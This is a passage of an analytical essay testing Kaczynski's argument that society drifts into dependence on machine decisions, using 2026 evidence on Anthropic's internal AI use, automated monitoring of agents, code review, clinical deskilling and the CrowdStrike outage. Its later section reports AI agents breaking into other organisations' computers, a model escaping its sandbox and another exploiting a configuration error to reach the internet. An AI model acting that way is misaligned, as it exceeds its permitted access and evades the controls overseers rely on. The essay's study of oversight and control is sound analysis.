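These numbers need some caution because Anthropic was studying itself with its own product. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A model that overrates Claude's independence would inflate the result. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to check key measurements.

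Even if the figures are right, they do not show that Claude controls a quarter of the research, because a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work. The psychologist Gary Marcus made a similar objection to an earlier Anthropic report, *When AI builds itself*, which said that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Tom's Hardware quotes him calling the report a "bait and switch", because it showed faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself. His objection weakens the claim of self-improvement more than it weakens the drift argument, in which people go on directing the machines for most of the process while the amount left for them to direct shrinks.

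According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Machines thus make most of the decisions about what people need to look at. This may well be the best use of scarce human attention, but it is also another example of the transfer of decisions to machines that Kaczynski described.

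An internal study at Anthropic suggests why handing decisions to machines is attractive. When people are the slowest part of a process, the easiest way to speed it up is to ask them less often. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026, yet spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A Russian account of the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything from employees' Claude sessions could take more than half the working week.

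The same study found that beginners fell from 27% of the technical staff Anthropic hired in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. Beginners would have learned the work by doing it, so the change resembles the loss of practice in the invented office. But the company was also growing fast and restructuring, and the study was not an experiment, so AI may not be the main cause.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how much delegating work to AI improves results at Anthropic, after examining the company's research for 11 weeks. Its main finding, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with great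 uncertainty, and employees told it that AI still served mainly as an assistant.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also measures only speed, and a decision can be better in other ways. Employees thought the gain was much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they estimated they were around 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Still, people decide what to delegate partly by how much they think it helps, and they may greatly overestimate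 this.

### Competition as a motive

Better results are a fairly weak motive, because people can decide that something else matters more. If the invented office had no rivals, the owners could stop the transfers in any year and give up half a point. They might accept that loss to keep staff who understand the business. If a rival kept handing decisions to machines, customers would begin to leave, and the owners would have to delegate or close.

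Anthropic gives both motives for its own use of Claude. The company said in its filing for a stock market listing that internal use makes its teams more productive and speeds up development, "further strengthening our leadership position" (quoted in Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). According to a public statement that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reprinted on his website, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

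Competition also changes what "better" means. It can correct some of the errors that worried Christiano, because a company misled by a bad measure might lose business to one that wasn't. But it corrects only the errors that lose a company customers, money or power. If discouraging appeals is profitable, an insurer that does it will do well.

Kaczynski knew in 1995 that rivalry drives technology. In paragraph 191 of the manifesto, he writes that each side in a conflict wants technological power to gain an advantage over the other, most clearly in rivalries between nations. In paragraph 195, he mocks Americans who panic that the Japanese will get ahead, but treats the fear that dictatorships will overtake democracies as more reasonable. He wrote both paragraphs to advise revolutionaries on which conflicts to encourage and to explain why the revolution had to be worldwide. In paragraph 173,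 however, he did not use rivalry to explain why people would hand over decisions to machines.

### The theory of self-propagating systems

Sixteen years later, Kaczynski made competition the centre of his argument. *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (Kaczynski, 2011) defines a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing larger or more powerful or by producing new systems that share some of its traits. His examples include wolf packs, nations, corporations and political parties. The members need not intend this, just as bees do not intend to propagate their hive. One system can contain others, as a tribe contains bands and a band contains individuals.

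He argues that natural selection acts on all such systems, because those with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread. He admits that this is a tautology. He then offers seven propositions that he finds plausible but says he cannot prove. Two of them bear directly on the drift into dependence.

According to Proposition 2, selection favours, in the short term, systems that pursue their own short-term advantage with little regard for long-term consequences. Kaczynski imagines a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. Clearing more land lets a kingdom feed more people and raise a larger army, so a kingdom that alone spares its trees out of concern for the future is conquered by its neighbours. The reckless kingdoms take over the region, cut down the forest and eventually collapse together.

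Proposition 3, which follows from this, is that systems within a larger system tend to become dependent on it and on its particular conditions. Preparing to survive without the larger system uses resources, so competitors that skip the preparations have more left for competing. Kaczynski compares this with the evolution of land animals, which benefited from losing their gills even though they could then no longer live without air. He adds that the proposition must be applied with common sense, because a family of hunter-gatherers can sometimes survive without its band.

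The 2011 theory fills a gap in the 1995 argument. In paragraph 173, dependence is a side effect of convenience, and a prudent society might avoid it by keeping people in practice. In the 2011 theory, competition puts anyone who takes this precaution at a disadvantage. If one of two rival offices paid its staff to rehearse decisions that machines already made, its costs would be higher in every year that the machines worked. It would be better prepared for a breakdown, but it might go out of business before one happened.

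But the theory also leads to a different ending from the one Kaczynski imagined in 1995, in which machines run a society that cannot do without them. By 2011 he argued that fast transport and communication produce a few very powerful global systems, which compete without restraint until complex life can no longer survive on Earth. He expected this to happen even if machines replaced human beings, since machine systems would face the same selection, so he thought neither humans nor machines would run society for long.

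Kaczynski considers the objection that the competing powers might agree to restrain themselves. He answers that the world's leading powers had failed to agree on eliminating war or nuclear weapons, or on limiting carbon emissions. These examples show that agreement is hard, but not that it is impossible, and the difference matters to his argument. Restraint puts a kingdom in the forest at a disadvantage because its rivals don't practise it. If every kingdom had to leave the same share of its trees standing, the careful ones would lose nothing.

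The theory is also in tension with Kaczynski's reply to one objection, that the cells of an animal's body cooperate without destroying one another. He replies that this cooperation took selection among millions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years, and that the global systems, which number only dozens or perhaps hundreds, are too few for selection to produce it. But if selection is that inefficient among so few systems, it is also less certain to eliminate the cautious ones. He could answer that short-term recklessness brings quick advantages, so selection for it needs fewer trials. That is quite plausible among thousands of competing companies, but among a handful of governments or AI developers, the decisions of a few people may matter more than his theory allows.

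## Why machine decisions could no longer be refused

In the last three steps of paragraph 173, the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, the machines are then in effective control, and people cannot switch them off because doing so "would amount to suicide". Without these steps, people could take back a decision whenever they disliked the results, so delegating decisions to machines would be fairly easy to live with.

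### Making a decision and checking it

Kaczynski predicts that people will be unable to make the decisions intelligently, but he doesn't ask whether they could still check the results. People can often check a result they couldn't have produced themselves. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. Similarly, a passenger who can't fly a plane can still tell whether it landed in the right city.

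Other decisions are about as hard to check as to make. If a machine sets interest rates and a recession follows, economists may argue for years about whether a different rate would have prevented it. Many of the decisions that keep a society running are probably like this, because each affects many others and nobody can go back and test the alternative. But people would notice quickly if the power failed or the shops were empty, so they could probably still recognise a disaster long after they had lost the ability to tell a good decision from a mediocre one.

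Whether a system is too complex for people to run also depends on how much time they have. Engineers might understand any single adjustment to a power grid after a week of study, but the grid needs it within seconds. The system's design matters too. A clerk can run a railway timetable that repeats every hour, but not one that changes every minute to suit demand. Some complexity therefore comes from delegation itself, since only machines make the second timetable workable, but Kaczynski writes as if complexity simply grows. People could keep the railway simple enough to run themselves by keeping the hourly timetable and carrying fewer passengers, unless competition forced them to change.

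### Reviewers who run out of time

Software companies provide evidence about what happens to checking when machines produce more work. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads and approves before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

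The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

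The reviewers seem to have been no more lenient with AI-written code than with their colleagues' code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the others, and took about 20% longer to do so. Human review became less common for all code because there was too much to read. This differs from the stage Kaczynski describes, because the reviewers could presumably still understand the code, and the company could have restored the old level of checking by hiring more reviewers or producing less code.

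It had little obvious reason to do so. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that the AI reviewers worked well, but these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. The researchers conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They caution that the company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so changes elsewhere may be smaller.

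The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the strongest signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

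When people review AI-written code, they may put more work into it than into human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing.

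### Doctors who worked with AI

A loss of skill is harder to reverse than a shortage of time. The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and the centres used it on some days but not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

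The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in 648 examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine almost twice as many patients in the second period, which may have made doctors more rushed. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest drops, which would be expected if those rates were high partly by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to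 a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urged caution in attributing the result to AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill in this way.

The study also suggests that delegation can make a machine look better than it is. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with it and 22.4% on days without it, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. The differences between the AI-assisted rate and the other two could be due to chance. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of such systems by comparing them with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. If so, someone deciding whether to delegate could see a gain that came partly from people getting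 worse.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were almost the same in the last phase as in the first.

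For the experienced doctors, the odds in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two teams counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a small change in the less experienced group.

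Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it easier to take decisions back from machines. But every doctor in both studies had first learned to work without AI, including the less experienced Norwegians, who had each done at least 100 colonoscopies. The studies therefore don't show what would happen with a generation that never learned to work without AI, which is the case that matters most for Kaczynski's argument.

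### Controlling what nobody understands

Kaczynski moves directly from the claim that people cannot make the decisions to the claim that the machines are in effective control. A lecturer at Gresham College (2026) drew a similar conclusion about AI: "If we cannot read a system, we cannot control or govern it." But the same lecturer described how people manage language models whose answers they cannot fully verify. They filter the models' inputs and outputs, monitor their behaviour and keep humans involved in decisions. These methods control a system from outside and can work to some extent even if nobody understands what happens inside it.

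People have long directed experts whose work they could not follow. A hospital's trustees may know nothing about surgical technique, but they can tell the surgeons which operations to prioritise, compare their survival rates with another hospital's and dismiss a surgeon whose patients keep dying. To do this, they need a way to tell whether the surgeons met the goal, which raises the problem of checking again. They also need competing surgeons who make different mistakes, and someone to replace the surgeon they dismiss.

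Much of this also applies to machines if there are several to choose from. Paragraph 173 treats "the machines" as a single party and concludes that people would have to accept "all of the machines' decisions". But a patient who cannot do without doctors can still refuse an operation one doctor recommends and ask another. Similarly, a society that could not do without machines might still replace one machine with another, which would give it a practical choice about any particular decision. To rule this out, Kaczynski would have to add that either the machines would all decide alike or nobody could tell which of them decided better.

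That premise is plausible. Machines trained on similar data or built by the same company might make the same mistakes, and comparing them would then reveal little. But Kaczynski does not argue for the premise, and it is a stronger claim than that people have come to depend on machines in general.

### When machines do the checking

Kaczynski could reply that the checks will drift as well. Setting goals, comparing rivals and dismissing failures all require information, and people may come to rely on machines to supply it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers had used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. A quarter had used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 14% had AI agents assign reviews to other agents. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code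 may have driven developers to use AI for review. However, 89% checked whether AI comments were valid, so most had not simply deferred to it.

This weakens human control more if the checking machine tends to make the same errors as the machine it checks. Suppose a machine gets 5% of its decisions wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten would let through errors in 0.5% of all decisions. A checker built from the same model might miss eight errors in ten, and would let through errors in 4%. It would also report errors in only 1% of decisions, compared with 4.5% for the better checker, so a manager who relied on its reports would conclude that the first machine was doing unusually well.

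People could discover this without checking every decision. If they examined 100 of the approved decisions at random, they would find about four errors on average with the bad checker, and the chance of finding none would be below 2%. The sample does not have to grow with the number of decisions, so a small staff could audit a machine that made millions. However, the sample must be random. At Anthropic, for example, machines narrow down the transcripts that people see, so people cannot tell from those transcripts alone what the machines overlooked.

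Random checks also require people who can recognise an error. However many decisions machines make, people can still check them if enough people keep the skill to judge a few. If they lose that skill, or if the decisions are too complex for anyone to judge afterwards, Kaczynski's reply succeeds. The code review figures show that people are handing over much of the routine checking, but not that they can no longer do it.

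### The "normal technology" view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that safety doesn't require choosing between trusting the AI and having a person approve each of its actions. Approving every action wastes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They put more trust in methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

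The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted look rather like the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, this is a reason to choose a better form of oversight. For example, a company could approve minor changes automatically and have its reviewers check only changes to the software that handles payments.

Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so the system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. A program with no access to a company's bank account cannot spend the company's money, however intelligent it is. This is a good objection to paragraph 173, where Kaczynski moves from machines that make better decisions to machines that are in control. Even a machine that decides better needs permission to act,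 and people can withhold it from one they do not understand.

But people also set those limits, and they can relax them one at a time. The company might let the program pay small bills to save a clerk's time, then larger bills because it made no mistakes with the small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor show that people have the means to keep control, which refutes the idea that more intelligent machines must automatically take it. It is less certain that people would keep using those means if they had to give something up to do so.

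*What will be left for us to work on?*, a later piece on the authors' website, defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kaczynski's scenario needs no discontinuity, so the exception does not cover it. If he is right, people could lose control while AI still behaved like a normal technology.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee AI systems acting as oracles that chief executives could defer to on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. This is the poster's summary, but the example helps distinguish formal from effective control. An executive who signs whatever the machine recommends still has formal control of the company, but whether she has effective control depends on what would happen if she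 refused.

Her record of approvals does not show whether she is in control. A good deputy learns what the boss would reject and never proposes it, so the boss can be in control without ever saying no. A better test would be to plant a few bad recommendations among the real ones and see whether she caught them. She would also have to be able to act on a refusal. Her approval would be a formality if a single refusal would ruin the company, but she would still be in control if it could use another adviser or go back to its old methods.

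### What it would take to switch the machines off

Kaczynski treats switching the machines off as a single act with a fatal result. Whether it would be fatal depends on whether people could get essential services running by hand before the reserves ran out.

Suppose machines run the depots that supply all of a town's food, and the town has 10 days' food in store. Trained staff could get the depots working by hand in 3 days, with a week's food left. Without trained staff, this would take 60 days, and the food would run out 50 days too early. The machines could be equally intelligent in both cases, and the town could rely on them just as much from day to day, but switching them off would be suicide only if nobody had kept the skills to run the depots by hand.

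The passage leaves out several options open to the untrained town. It could store six times as much food before switching anything off. It could ration, although half rations would make the food last only 20 days. Or it could close one depot at a time. While one depot is closed, the town loses a tenth of its supply and uses one day's worth of stored food every ten days. If staff from all ten depots spent 60 days learning to run the first one by hand, the town would use 6 days' worth. The staff could then restore each of the other nine in 3 days, using another 2.7 days' worth in total. After 87 days, people would be running every depot, with 1.3 days' worth of food still in store.

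| How the town shuts down | Time to restore a depot | Days' worth of food needed | Result with 10 days in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| All depots at once, trained staff | 3 days | 3 | Survives |
| All depots at once, no trained staff | 60 days | 60 | Food runs out on day 10 |
| The same, on half rations | 60 days | 30 | Food runs out on day 20 |
| One depot at a time, staff learn at the first | 60 days, then 3 days each | 8.7 | Survives |

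The staggered plan assumes that the remaining machines keep working normally. This is reasonable if the town just wants its skills back, but risky if people are switching the machines off because they no longer trust them. The plan also assumes that people can run the depots as well as the machines did. The town must restore manual operation in time to survive, but that may not be enough. If people could deliver only 80% as much food as the machines did, the store would eventually run out however carefully they managed the change, unless the town could live on less.

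The competitive pressure described earlier would push towns to cut their reserves and training. The cuts are avoidable, because a government can require every supplier to maintain both, as many governments already require banks to hold capital and hospitals to have backup generators.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. People will accept a machine's decision if it does them less harm than a shutdown would. People in the trained town could refuse a moderately bad decision because a shutdown would mean three difficult days, while those in the untrained town would have to accept almost anything short of starvation. Kaczynski describes only this extreme, but people would lose some of their power to refuse well before reaching it. Even at the extreme, they would have no reason to accept decisions that would kill them anyway.

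### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The outage is a partial test of the condition because many organisations lost computers they relied on, all at once and without warning. It is only partial because the machines were not making society's decisions in Kaczynski's sense, and nobody had chosen to switch them off.

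In England, many family doctors lost access to their appointment and patient record systems. NHS England said surgeries could fall back on paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Surgeries worked more slowly, but staff still knew how to treat patients without the computers, so essential care could continue during the repairs.

Delta Air Lines had more trouble, and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said one of its crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes the shutdown caused. Delta still had its aircraft and pilots, but apparently it could not match them by hand quickly enough. The company estimated the cost at about $500 million, which it could afford, and its passengers could wait or fly with other airlines. The reserves therefore lasted longer than the restoration took.

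Delta's difficulty also illustrates the difference between making a decision and checking it. Anyone can see whether a flight has a crew, but reassigning thousands of crew members at once is very hard. People who can check a schedule can reject a bad one while a machine is available to produce another. When the machine is off, checking is of little use, and people need to be able to make the schedule themselves.

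Both cases fit the condition, but neither tests it very severely. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows machines were affected, so most of the systems that supplied food, power and money kept working. People could also quickly repair the computers and go back to using them. After a deliberate shutdown, they would have to manage without the machines permanently, and a few days of paper records and cancelled flights are weak evidence that they could.

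## Whether society would notice and resist

Dependence on machines takes years to build, and for most of that time people could still stop it without much disruption. They could keep staff practised at the work, refuse to hand more of it to machines, or pass a law against doing so. In paragraph 173 Kaczynski writes only that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift", without explaining why nobody would object along the way. His reasons are in other parts of the manifesto, mostly where he discusses other technologies.

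### Why Kaczynski expected little resistance

In paragraph 127, Kaczynski argues that people may be free to refuse a technology at first but later find they can't do without it. His example is the car. When cars were new, anyone who preferred to walk could keep walking. Then cities changed to suit drivers, until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops. Walkers came to need cars because of other people's choices, without anyone forcing them to drive.

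The same thing could happen with decisions. Suppose a bank lets customers choose whether a machine or a loan officer considers their application, and the officer costs the bank $100,000 a year. If 1,000 customers a year choose the officer, each application costs $100. If half of them switch to the machine, the cost rises to $200, and when only 100 are left it is $1,000. At some point the bank eliminates the officer's job. The last 100 customers will notice, but by then they are a small minority asking for something expensive, and most of the people who might have supported them have already switched.

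A law could require the bank to keep the desk open, but Kaczynski doubted that people would campaign for such laws for long. In paragraph 132 he argues that people work harder for a reward than to avoid a harm, so few opponents of technology will persist. He thought most would relax after a solid victory and turn to more agreeable things, while scientists kept working in their laboratories. He adds in paragraph 138 that technology offers clear material advantages, whereas freedom is an abstraction that means different things to different people. The bank's customers, for example, would find it easier to measure what they save by choosing the machine than what they lose.

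Paragraphs 152, 153 and 159 contain the manifesto's best explanation for a lack of resistance, but they discuss the control of human behaviour through drugs, education and propaganda rather than the drift into dependence. Kaczynski expects this control to arrive without any totalitarian intention, as a series of sensible responses to problems such as alcoholism and crime. A psychiatrist who prescribes an antidepressant, for example, is doing the patient a favour. He writes that the public would certainly resist if someone tried to introduce such control all at once, but that a long sequence of small advances will meet "no rational and effective public resistance".

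Kaczynski doesn't apply this argument to machine decisions. The extension is natural, but it weakens his case. Techniques that make people docile reduce resistance as they spread, but a machine that sets insurance premiums doesn't make its customers any more docile. Delegation also has obvious victims, because the people who used to make the decisions may lose their jobs and have good reason to complain in public. More people would therefore probably resist the drift than would resist the treatments Kaczynski had in mind.

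### The rebellion he did expect

Kaczynski expected people to resist industrial society. In paragraph 134, after concluding that technology is a stronger social force than the wish for freedom, he predicts that the system will face several decades of severe stress, partly because of alienation and rebellion. In paragraph 150 he counts terrorism, sabotage and anti-government groups among the threats to its survival. He thought the struggle would probably be settled within 40 to 100 years, that is, between 2035 and 2095.

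The passage describes a system that has already survived that struggle. Kaczynski writes in paragraph 163 that by then the system will have had to make people "sufficiently docile". On this reading, nobody resists the drift because the people who would have resisted have already lost.

That explanation is coherent, but it makes the drift argument depend on a much larger claim about psychological and biological control. Kurzweil's and Joy's readers saw the passage without the earlier paragraphs, and many of them probably assumed that the steps were too small to provoke resistance. That argument is better than Kaczynski's, because the drift could then begin in a society as unruly as today's, but its defenders have to explain why such a society would not stop it.

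### Jedlička's criticism

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech researcher Petr Jedlička criticised recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI, without discussing Kaczynski. He concentrated on the gradual disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and co-authors and on a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

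Jedlička objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes the risk worse. For example, people lose their jobs, which reduces their influence, which makes it easier to replace more of them. He argues that there would also be feedback in the other direction, as when job losses lead to strikes and strikes lead to limits on AI. He thinks the scenarios leave out organised opposition almost entirely, apart from a brief suggestion by Kulveit and co-authors that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution.

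He concludes that the scenarios rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. He cites a counterargument from the historian Alex Roland, who compared an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. Jedlička expects a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. Those people may organise better than earlier victims of automation because many of them will be highly skilled.

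The charge of determinism fits the manifesto as a whole better than it fits the passage on dependence. In paragraph 129 Kaczynski writes that technological progress "marches in only one direction", and that only the overthrow of the whole system could reverse it. In paragraph 173, however, people choose every step because they like the results. Kaczynski leaves out organised choice by unions, parties and courts, and Jedlička's criticism does apply to that omission. He writes about "people" letting machines decide as if everyone gained by it.

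Jedlička's historical examples are less damaging. He cites the Luddites and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines, but he grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Kaczynski claims in paragraph 159 that resistance will not be rational and effective, so a failed revolt is not evidence against his claim. Jedlička also mentions the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which is a better counterexample. The union demanded rules on the use of AI and won some of them while the studios still needed its members.

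Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. Under the drift argument, the outcome would depend on when that unrest came. People who rebelled while they could still run hospitals and power grids themselves might take back control. If they waited until nobody had the skills, they could destroy the machines but would have nothing to replace them with.

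Another objection is that countries may adopt AI at different speeds. Jedlička expects this because European states protect workers more than the United States does and the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy. Kaczynski treats the system as one interlocking whole, which leaves little room for such differences. If one country kept people in charge of its hospitals, others could see whether its patients fared worse, and copy it if the patients did just as well. Competition would hurt the cautious country only if mach­ines made decisions so much better that the improvement outweighed what the country gained by not depending on them.

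### Whether resistance would weaken

Defenders of the drift argument can reply that resistance will exist at first and then fade. In paragraph 130, Kaczynski argues that technology threatens freedom in many ways at once, including surveillance, propaganda and genetic engineering. He says holding back any one of these would take a long struggle, so people feel overwhelmed and give up. Kulveit and co-authors add that changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

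The writers' strike, for example, put pressure on the studios because they could not get enough good scripts elsewhere. If machines could write scripts that audiences liked, another strike would cost the studios much less. The union would also have fewer members paying dues, and so less money to lobby for a law. Workers would lose political power along with their bargaining power, so the opposition Jedlička expects would be weakest when people needed it most.

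This is a good reply, but connections between parts of society can also spread resistance. Workers who can no longer win by striking can still vote, and one successful lawsuit can change how every employer uses a system. The manifesto does not establish that these connections weaken resistance more than they spread it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them.

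### The responses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 people had unusually good reasons to resist. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards, in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computers. The best known was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, an AI company.

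On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its part in that attack, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171.

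The letter is evidence against paragraph 131, where Kaczynski writes that technicians almost always choose their technical work when it conflicts with freedom. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. But the employees asked only for the option to slow down later, and signing did not require them to give up any work.

OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The second came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed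 training on 1 October.

Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally worldwide. He stressed that he did not mean halting progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

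President Trump's administration repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, and he instead praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed on internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee both. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also set up a Super Intelligence Force to help keep America in the lead. The force is to describe AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

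The companies renewed their appeal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law but still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

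These events support Jedlička's main point. Harmful incidents led to opposition within weeks and, according to KTVU, widened support for caution, whereas Kaczynski expected a rush of new threats to make people apathetic. However, Jedlička expected AI entrepreneurs to lead the loyalists, but several of them asked for limits and the government refused. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules their smaller rivals could not afford.

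### Sudden incidents and slow dependence

Kaczynski expected the public to fight a sudden change but accept a gradual one, so each of these responses counts against the drift argument only if it was meant to prevent the drift into dependence.

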